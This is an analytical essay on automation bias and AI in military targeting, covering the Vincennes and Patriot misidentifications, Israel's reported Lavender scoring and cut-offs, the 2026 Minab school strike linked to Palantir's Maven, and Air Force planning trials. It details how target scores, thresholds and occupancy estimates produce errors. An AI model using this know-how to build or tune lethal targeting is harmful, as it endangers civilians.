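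The airliner's Mode III signal did not prove that it was a civilian aircraft, because Iranian military aircraft were known to send Mode III signals too, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. An officer had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule. The sailor missed it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the schedule involved two time zones.

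The second mistake was a petty officer's repeated reports, in the last minute or so, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the same readout but did not look at it. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The captain was following a gun battle with Iranian boats on the ship's large screens, which could not display altitude. Medical experts attributed the false reports to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misperceive whatever contradicts that expectation.

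Captain Will Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired, and his final decision took less than a minute. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but held back because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings, and he fired when it was about ten miles away.

Senior officers disagreed about whether the errors mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, arguing that the captain would have treated the aircraft as a threat even without the F-14 label. Local orders told ships to label all aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Like the Patriot software's use of a missing IFF reply, these orders required an aircraft to prove that it was friendly. Crist had them corrected. Both officers defended the captain,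 and Crowe placed most of the blame on Iran, so they were hardly neutral judges of responsibility. The tapes are stronger evidence because they contradict the Navy's own crew and agree with data from another ship.

The case is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion. The crew acted on what a colleague said without looking at Aegis's altitude reading, so they could not have rejected it in favour of their own judgement. The F-14 label came from trusting a single signal too much.

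Even so, more distrust of machines could have helped only the Patriot crew, who might have held fire long enough for the Tornado to change course. On the *Vincennes*, the altitude reading was correct, and the officers needed to believe it over their colleagues. Crowe therefore recommended showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Pentagon also planned psychological tests for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

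### Did the Army and the Navy differ?

The 2024 study by Kahn and colleagues, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares Patriot and Aegis to argue that organisations shape automation bias. Both systems can identify tracks automatically, recommend targets to an operator or fire without an order. In CSET's account, the Army made automatic engagement the default and trained operators by rote, while the Navy relied more on human judgement. Several qualified sailors helped identify each track, even when the system could do it automatically, and a 1991 training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty.

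The comparison is useful but has weaknesses. Under the same manual, sailors were to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and it gave no correct IFF reply, which is how the Patriot crew treated the Tornado. The two services also had different tasks. A crew facing ballistic missiles needs more automation than one facing aircraft, so the Army's default may have reflected the threat as much as its attitude to machines. Hawley, a severe critic of the Army, accepts that large missile attacks could overwhelm people who insisted on controlling each shot.

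The contrast is harder to maintain after 22 December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi forces and shot it down as it was about to land on the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18.

The Navy's investigation, described in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, found problems much like those of 2003. The ship's IFF system was not working properly, and the sailors on watch did not know it. Its data link had been unreliable for weeks, and the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Investigators blamed the captain and judged his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", but they also found that his team could not help him regain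 an understanding of the situation. After someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, almost five minutes passed without a cease-fire order, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

The Navy later found that the IFF fault affected other ships too, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis. The *Gettysburg*'s crew had a larger team and a tradition of human judgement, but still made the same mistake that the Patriot crew made with the Tornado. In both cases, nobody making the decision knew that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had failed.

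## Scores and cut-offs in Israel's Lavender system

Lavender is a machine-learning system that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reportedly used in Gaza to find suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad for air strikes. According to press accounts, it scored almost everyone in Gaza, and people who scored above a cut-off went onto a list that reached 37,000 names.

The IDF disputes this, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully check the reports without access to the systems. Two investigations supply most of the detail. Abraham's *Lavender* (2024) relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. Dwoskin (2024) interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained documents for a *Washington Post* investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Most of these sources are anonymous, and some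 may have talked to both reporters, so the two accounts may not independently confirm each other.

### How Lavender scored people

In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) say the data included phone locations, communications, camera footage, payments and family ties. Rehak, a computer scientist, says the IDF analysed it with positive-unlabelled learning. This method starts with a few confirmed militants and a much larger group of people whose status is unknown. The software then scores each person in the larger group from 1 to 100 according to how closely they resemble the confirmed cases.

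According to Dwoskin's sources, the factors that could raise a score included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing address or phone number, and appearing in Hamas files. Lavender dates from 2020, but after October 2023 most people in Gaza had to leave their homes, many of them repeatedly, so a change of address became much weaker evidence of militancy. It is not publicly known whether the engineers adjusted for this.

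Turning resemblance into a probability takes a further assumption. The simplest version of the method treats the confirmed cases as a random sample of all militants, which gives:

P(confirmed | data) = *k* · P(militant | data)

Here *k* is the share of militants whom the army has already confirmed. Suppose the software gives a man a 0.2 chance of being among the confirmed cases. If the engineers believe that *k* is 0.25, they divide 0.2 by 0.25 and conclude that he is 80% likely to be a militant. If *k* is really 0.5, the correct figure is 40%. The value of *k* cannot be determined from the training data alone, because they contain no confirmed civilians. It is unclear whether Lavender's engineers used this version, but any score calculated this way depends on a similar assumption.

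Lavender's scores also depend on the examples used to train it. A source who had worked with its training team said the examples of Hamas operatives included civil defence workers, according to Fortune (2024), which relayed Abraham's report without verifying it. Software that learns from these workers' phone records will give high scores to other people with similar records. A test against the same labels would not reveal a problem, because the software would be reproducing its examples accurately.

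### How the cut-off produced a list

Someone has to choose the cut-off score at which a person becomes a target. One officer told Abraham that the list peaked at 37,000 people but that its length kept changing, depending on "where you set the bar" for a Hamas operative. A broader definition brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Another source described constant pressure for more targets and said that on days when too few people scored high enough, the army attacked using a lower cut-off.

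Some of that pressure came from Israel's political leadership. In a strongly critical article, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. According to that account, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets. When commanders want a certain number of targets, they have to set the cut-off at whatever score yields that number, and that cut-off determines the error rate.

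At first the army used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence or finding out why Lavender had selected a name.

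An analyst could open the data behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from software or from human intelligence. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told Dwoskin. A commander therefore had no reason to doubt a borderline match more than a well-documented one.

### The Israeli military's account

In its 2024 response to the *Guardian*, the IDF denied using any AI system to identify terrorists or predict who might be one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Under its directives, analysts must examine each target independently, and commanders must weigh the expected harm to civilians for each strike. The IDF later told Dwoskin that its tools had, if anything, reduced that harm and made a human-led process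 more accurate.

The denial that any system makes predictions about people is hard to reconcile with what three people told Dwoskin about Lavender's scores. The statement about directives is easier to reconcile with the officers' accounts, because it concerns what analysts were supposed to do, while the officers described actual practice.

A later Associated Press investigation, published by Fortune (2025), used internal documents and interviews with current and former Israeli officials. It reported that AI target selection could go wrong because of faulty data or flawed algorithms, among other reasons. In September 2026, *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) introduced a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Abraham and Szor write that in many cases the person the army meant to kill was not in the house it bombed. Even a perfectly accurate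 identity score would not prevent that error.

The IDF rejected the film's allegations on 11 September, saying nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served in the army. By 1 October it was describing them as junior intelligence personnel whose testimony lacked corroboration, according to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026). Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the army also denied letting AI select targets. A witness's low rank is a fair reason to question his claims about national strategy, but a weak reason to question his account of how long he spent on each name.

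### How long the review took

One of the officers Abraham interviewed said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each one, just to make sure the target was a man. The army assumed that Lavender had made a mistake if the person was a woman, since the armed wings had no female members. The estimate of harm to civilians was a separate step.

In a footnote to their 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues call the early reports of decisions in seconds "likely incorrect" and say that Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Their source is Dwoskin's investigation.

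Dwoskin reports longer reviews, with analysts taking between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation from Lavender or from the Gospel, a related system that mainly proposes buildings and other sites. But the same article supports much of Abraham's account. The army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one when the war began. Poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any confirmation. One source said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male.

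Both sets of times could be accurate. Dwoskin's range covers two systems and many analysts early in the war, while Abraham's figure is one officer's description of his own checks under the sweeping approval. Dwoskin gives no duration for the male-only checks, but they are unlikely to have taken three minutes. Kahn and colleagues are right that 20-second checks were not universal, but their source does not rule out such quick checks and makes them more plausible.

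Staffing also limited how many long reviews were possible. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers worked in the target centre, around the clock. If all of them had reviewed names for eight hours a day, a list of 30,000 would have taken about 62 days at five hours per name, and less than a day at three minutes per name.

The other half of the footnote, about what commanders accepted, is more persuasive and fits Abraham's account. If officers approved names because their superiors had told them to adopt the list, knowing that about 10% were wrong, automation bias is not the main explanation, because the army had decided how much checking to do. However, Dwoskin's article describes looser rules for confirming a target and for civilian casualties, not commanders choosing a confidence level. Abraham's source describes a cut-off that fell when targets ran short.

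The material a reviewer sees may matter more than the time spent on it. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* gives a fictional example in which a man scores seven on a ten-point scale with a cut-off of seven, and an analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject him. She sees machine-translated posts she cannot verify and a list of his contacts, runs out of time and confirms the score. Even an hour with this material would not have given her an independent check, because the score came from the same data. A report from a human source might have provided one, so the cut from two such reports to one, and sometimes none, was important.

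### How the cut-off sets the number of errors

Suppose 90% of the names on a list are right, whatever its length. The table shows how many wrong names remain after a review catches a given share of them.

| Share of errors caught | Wrong names left on a list of 1,000 | Wrong names left on a list of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3,000 |
| 10% | 90 | 2,700 |
| 50% | 50 | 1,500 |
| 80% | 20 | 600 |
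| 95% | 5 | 150 |

Reviewers would have to catch almost 97% of the errors on the long list to leave as few as there are on the unreviewed short list. If they checked only that each person was male, the only errors they would catch would be women. If one wrong name in ten belonged to a woman, this check would leave 2,700 of the 3,000 wrong names on the list.

Those 3,000 people would be about one in 770 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. A system can classify nearly everyone correctly and still produce a list with many errors, as with the missile detector that was right on 99.9% of days.

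The table understates the errors in the long list, because a longer list usually comes from a lower cut-off, and people with lower scores are more likely to be wrong matches. In the next example, also with made-up numbers, the army starts with a cut-off of 85 and then lowers it to 80.

| Score | People | Right | Wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100 | 10,000 | 99% | 100 |
| 90–94 | 10,000 | 93% | 700 |
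| 85–89 | 10,000 | 78% | 2,200 |
| 80–84 | 7,000 | 60% | 2,800 |

With the cut-off at 85, the list has 30,000 names and is 90% right overall, so a random sample would give a figure close to the one the army reportedly found. But 22% of the people just above the cut-off are wrongly listed. Lowering the cut-off to 80 makes the list 23% longer and nearly doubles the errors, from 3,000 to 5,800. Anyone still using the error rate from the old sample would expect only 3,700.

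Sampling error adds less uncertainty than this. If the sample had 300 names, the true accuracy would probably be between about 86.5% and 93.5%, or roughly 2,000 to 4,000 errors in a list of 30,000. A larger sample would narrow that range, but the result would still apply only to the cut-off in use when staff drew the sample. To learn the error rate near the cut-off, staff would have to sample the lowest-scoring names on the list separately, and do so again each time the cut-off changed.

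Abraham's sources said the sample tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which governed Gaza as well as fighting Israel. The IDF's statement defines a lawful target more narrowly, as a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or someone taking a direct part in hostilities. A police officer or a clerk may be affiliated with Hamas without meeting that definition. If a tenth of the 27,000 correctly identified affiliates had no military role, the list would contain another 2,700 people who were not lawful targets, all of whom would count as correct under the sample's test of affiliation.

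### The Gospel and the count of people at home

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) combines the predictions of hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks for tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An analyst vets each recommendation before a senior officer adds it to the target bank. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts had previously found 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the system produced 100 a day. On 2 November 2023 the IDF announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, Dwoskin reports.

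A separate program estimated whether people were still in the buildings. One soldier told Dwoskin that his unit used it for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The program counted the phones connected to a nearby mast and divided that count by the number of people thought to live in the district. If occupancy was 25% or less, the display showed a green light, and the case could go to a commander, who would decide whether to bomb.

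The formula counts anyone without an active phone as absent. In a district of 1,000 people, half of them children without phones, if half of the adults' phones are switched off or out of power, the program counts 250 people and shows green, although everyone is at home. The commander would see the same green light if three-quarters of the residents had left. Human Rights Watch (2024) likewise found that four of the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

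The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* presents supporters' argument that these systems help the army spare civilians. A good estimate of who is at home could do that, but the soldier thought this one was far too simple. He said that without AI, the army might have phoned residents to find out whether they were home, which would have taken much longer but been more accurate.

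## The Minab school strike and the Maven targeting system, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military's targeting data listed the building as part of an Iranian naval base, which it had once been. This label was an outdated record, whereas Lavender reportedly inferred from people's behaviour who might be a militant.

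US forces planned strikes in this war with the Maven Smart System, an AI-assisted program made by the American company Palantir, so people immediately suspected AI. Officials blamed human error instead, while Pentagon investigators have reportedly named overreliance on AI as one of the causes. Both explanations may be right, because the software did not create the wrong label but may have made people less likely to question it.

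### What the Maven Smart System does

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme to speed up targeting with AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes its two main parts. Image-recognition models search drone video and satellite pictures for vehicles, people and other objects. The Maven Smart System combines these detections with radar, text and other feeds on a single display. Google worked on the project at first but left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took its place.

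Military staff plan a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The system can suggest targets, help rank them, and calculate the fuel and munitions for an attack. It also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. Commanders still decide what to strike, so Maven is a decision-support system.

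Accounts differ on how much Claude contributed to target selection. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since a point of interest that an officer turns into a target could also be called a suggested target.

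Fixed sites such as naval bases usually enter the system from a target list kept by US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Analysts have compiled the list over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Albergotti's sources thought the Minab base was probably on it. They also said the military's AI was designed mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and much less to re-examine buildings already identified.

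The official information about each site is stored in MIDB, a database overseen by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Decoder, summarising an investigation in the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that its automated replacement is years behind schedule and that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. A planner using modern software could therefore see live video beside a label entered a decade earlier.

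### How the wrong label survived

The DIA classified the building as a military target when it belonged to the adjacent Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. Satellite images show that fences separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter summarising a Bloomberg investigation, says the building work ended in 2017. The table compares the changes at the site with the database entry.

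| Date | At the site | Entry in the target database |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 | The building is part of the naval base | Military |
| 2013 to 2017 | Walls and a separate entrance cut it off from the base | Military |
| 2018 | A satellite picture shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | Military |
| 2019 | A US analyst notices the changes and records them in another tool | Military |
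| February 2026 | Children are in class | Military |

The analyst's note could have corrected the entry seven years before the strike. But the tool was not linked to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the record. In a letter to the defence secretary, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school had "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target", and asked what formal procedures analysts have for raising such concerns.

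Old satellite pictures only partly explain this. The strike relied on imagery that was seven years old, according to a *New York Times* report that The Decoder cites, so it dated from about 2019, when the walls and the playground were already there. Either the reviewers did not look at the picture closely, or they saw what the label had led them to expect. Albergotti's sources described the changes as subtle and said that a reviewer who did not compare the picture with an older one would have had little reason for doubt.

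Two further checks might have exposed the error. Under US doctrine, a commander can request "target vetting", which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is optional, and nobody has said publicly whether CENTCOM requested it, although a former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. In the other check, staff review the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can send the site for a computer comparison of old and new images. Software might have compared the images better than the reviewers did, but this step starts only after a person becomes suspicious, and the label gave staff no reason for suspicion.

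The school was easy to find outside the military's own databases. Reuters found it in a list of Iranian businesses, and Albergotti concludes that an internet search could have prevented the strike.

### The strike and the number of dead

US officials said the air strikes on Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time. The provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later, according to Amnesty International (2026). CENTCOM fired on coordinates from the DIA's database. Most reports describe two Tomahawk cruise missiles, although in July The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still listed the number of munitions as an unanswered question.

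Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's final count as 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Earlier figures were mostly higher. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers, a total of 182, and a letter the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) released in July gives at least 175.

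The best estimate is about 156, because the prosecutor's figure is itemised and the UN's is almost the same. The two figures may not be fully independent, since the UN investigators could have used the prosecutor's records. The senators' letter, using the higher count, calls the strike the US military's worst incident of civilian harm since 1991, and that would probably be true even with the lowest of these counts.

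### What the Pentagon inquiry reportedly found

Within two weeks, a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026). CENTCOM received the findings of an independent investigation in April but did not publish them. An official told CNN that CENTCOM needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the organisation, according to Egypt Independent. By early July the Pentagon had still not requested the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike.

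Bloomberg published the fullest account of the inquiry in September 2026, based on interviews with officials involved in it. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026) summarises the causes as outdated intelligence, late updates of satellite images and excessive trust in AI. Erfan's newsletter, which is hostile to the Trump administration, adds the details.

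By this account, CENTCOM staff received an order for an extensive attack in the last days of February, and US forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had far less time to settle the target list than in earlier wars, and they used Maven to do in minutes what had previously taken hours. Some expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the sites on the list, but it did not do so for Minab.

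Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20. Their job was to look for civilians near targets, and none of those who remained reviewed the Minab site. Wes Bryant, former chief of civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon's centre for this work, told The Intercept (2026) that the cuts affected 90% of posts. Bryant lost his job after objecting to them, so he is not a neutral source, but other officials describe cuts on the same scale. One told The Intercept (2026) in August that CENTCOM's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one.

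If an internet search takes about five minutes per site, checking 1,000 sites takes about 83 hours. Ten people could do that in a little over one working day, but one person could not finish in the 48 hours before the strikes, even without sleeping. Searches would not catch every outdated entry, and the old team might not have checked the list this way, but a search would probably have caught a mistake like the school.

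The Pentagon said in September that the incident was still under investigation. In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the investigation's report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months. The Pentagon had apparently not released it by early December, so everything known about its conclusions comes from officials speaking to the press.

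### How old data produces a confident error

A database entry does not become less assured as it ages. The word "military" looks the same on the day an analyst types it and ten years later, while the chance that it is still true falls. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.2% of listed military sites pass into civilian use each year. The share of entries that have become wrong after *t* years without a fresh look is then:

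1 − 0.998^*t*

| Years since anyone examined the site | Entries now wrong | Wrong entries among 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 10 | 2.0% | 20 |
| 20 | 3.9% | 39 |

At this rate, an attack on 1,000 sites with ten-year-old entries would hit about 20 civilian sites. The list would still be 98% accurate on average, which sounds reassuring. The real rate of change is unknown and surely differs between a missile silo and an office block in a town.

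Repeated reviews can make such an entry look better supported without making it more reliable. If each review drew on its own fresh evidence and caught 80% of the remaining errors, three reviews would reduce the 20 wrong entries to an average of 0.16 (20 × 0.2³). If the reviewers only reread the database, all 20 would remain, and the file would show that each of those targets had passed review three times. The 30 layers of verification behind the Soviet missile warning of 1983 may have had the same flaw.

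If Bloomberg's account is right, the lack of a warning from Maven had the same effect, and the result was an error of omission. Staff who expected the program to flag old intelligence would naturally have taken the absence of a flag as a good sign, but at Minab the program may not have had that function.

Three of CNN's sources gave a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts telling staff to verify old intelligence again, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". If they are right, the wrong label came with a warning, and Minab is less an example of a confident error than of people overriding a warning to save time.

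The two accounts can both be true if the alerts appeared in a different program from Maven, or if they concerned the age of an entry while staff expected Maven to find contradictions in its content. An alert based on age alone may also have been easy to dismiss. In a database where many entries are old, it would appear on a large share of the targets, nearly all of them still military, so it would barely help staff distinguish the school from a real base.

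### Whether AI was to blame

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software can compare more images and documents than a human team. Officials quoted by *The New York Times* also thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and described a human error common in wartime.

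These statements, made in March, mainly explain how the building was mislabelled. Nobody seriously disputes that people were responsible for that. The inquiry's reported finding about AI is about why nobody later caught the error. The March statements are weaker evidence on that question because the investigators had barely begun. Albergotti himself reports a concern that reviewers might approve targets without enough time to vet them.

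Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, looks for reasons to disqualify the target and flags "inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Erfan sees this as a repair of the gap that contributed to the strike. The change shows that Palantir considered such a check feasible, but it is not an admission of fault, since a company can improve a product without having been at fault before. It also makes the earlier division of responsibility look worse, because Palantir did not regard finding bad intelligence as its job, while some of its users believed the software was doing it.

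The new function's usefulness depends on what data it can read. If it sees only the old database entry, it has no evidence that the label is wrong. It would need current imagery, public maps or the notes in tools like the one the analyst used in 2019. Some targeting experts have proposed an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps, which would send any mismatch to a person. An enemy could list a base as a school, so a mismatch would justify a closer look but not automatic removal. Palantir has not published the share of outdated entries that its function catches. Without that figure, planners risk relying on the absence of a warning even more than they did before, though with better reason now that the system checks for outdated entries.

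Critics of the campaign put more weight on its speed. US forces hit 13,000 targets in the first month, according to O'Connor's (2026) *Newsweek* analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. O'Connor reports former officials' view that the AI systems largely worked as programmed but people could not keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a concern that approving targets could become a formality.

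The pace of the campaign cannot alone explain the Minab strike. Reviewers had missed the change for years before there was any time pressure, and with more time they might have confirmed the old label again. But a fast campaign removes the last chance to find old mistakes, and it acts on many of them on the same day. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism.

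The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building intentionally and had not hit it by accident while attacking the base. This fits the account of a stale label, in which the missiles hit the building the planners had chosen, but the planners were wrong about what it was. According to Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, the mission identified the crime as an indiscriminate attack resulting from a reckless failure to verify the target. Rona thought the mission could have argued its case more convincingly. The US State Department called the UN report not credible. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had similarly said that the use of outdated data showed a failure to take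 all feasible precautions.

### What is still unknown about Maven's part

It is unclear whether Maven proposed the site. Albergotti's sources believed that it came from CENTCOM's old list. The Arms Control Association writes that, according to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, the school was on "an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision". No other published account confirms this. Both accounts could be true if Maven ranked the old entry in a new list, which would have made a label that was ten years old look like a new recommendation.

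Nobody has said publicly whether Maven showed the planner a confidence score for the site or only the label. If it showed a score, what the score measured would matter more than how high it was. A score for how well a picture matches the category "building" could be high and correct without indicating who uses the building.

Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures do not settle the matter either. They are old for such a fast-changing technology, and they measure how well software recognises objects in images, whereas the school was already on file under the wrong description.

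The United States may not log whether it used AI in a particular strike, according to Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'*. If it doesn't, investigators would have to reconstruct Maven's role in the Minab strike from people's memories and from whatever data the program stored for other purposes.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

One strike cannot show whether Maven makes such errors more or less common. Airwars tried to answer that question with older data. In November 2026 it published Shabibi's analysis of Somalia, where US forces began using Maven's image recognition at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The analysis simply compared the two years before that month with the two years after it, using Airwars' own records of alleged US strikes and reported civilian casualties. Bot Mutiny's *Project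 Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the results, and the table adds the number of deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 came from the larger number of strikes and 19 from the higher average number of deaths per strike.

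The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. About nine of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians (one in seven), compared with about 31 of the 153 later ones (one in five). If the strikes are treated as independent events, the change in the share that harmed civilians has a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +17 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. The increase in the number of strikes is far too large to be due to chance, so any effect of Maven is more likely to have come from an increase in strikes than from worse accuracy.

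Even the increase in volume has other possible causes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. These changes all happened at around the same time, and any of them could have raised the number of strikes without AI.

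Shabibi acknowledges this. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, and he calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. His main, narrower claim is that he found no evidence for the view of Maven's supporters that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that claim, but they don't rule out a modest benefit concealed by the looser rules. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but it offered no figures from Somalia.

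Early versions of Maven were unreliable. According to Manson, the first models had a detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%. They may have done better in Somalia, since engineers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone video from that country. These figures do not separate missed objects from false detections, which are more likely to lead to an attack on civilians.

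A correct detection can be just as dangerous as an incorrect one. In 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. Barakat, a farm worker in the vehicle, later told NPR that he and two friends had been on their way home from an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

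If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating it as hostile. A test of vehicle detection would have counted the output as a success. To find out whether Maven reduces civilian harm, the Pentagon would have to record which strikes used it, what it showed the commander and who was later found dead, and compare those strikes with strikes made without it under the same rules of engagement.

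## AI-generated battle plans and the confidence of language models

Maven helps staff find and approve targets. Since 2025 the US Air Force has also been testing software that proposes how to attack them by choosing the aircraft, weapons and supporting forces. The software was much faster than trained staff, and in one exercise the best version also made far fewer mistakes. The remaining mistakes are hard to spot because a flawed plan can read like a sound one and nobody can look up the right answer before acting.

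### The DASH exercises

The Air Force calls the series the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Programmers from several companies and one military team spend about two weeks at a time in Las Vegas building planning tools alongside battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft during an operation. A larger exercise, MASH, linked three kinds of tool in a chain. The results in the table come from Air Force officers and the service's press office.

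| Exercise | Task for the software | Comparison | Speed | Options | Judged workable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | List possible actions, such as attack or resupply | The same staff without the software | Decisions 7 times faster | 3 times as many valid ones | Errors on a par with the staff's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to identified targets | Staff without the software | 10 plans in 8 seconds; staff took 16 minutes for 3 | 30 times as many | On a par with the staff; 70% for one tool |
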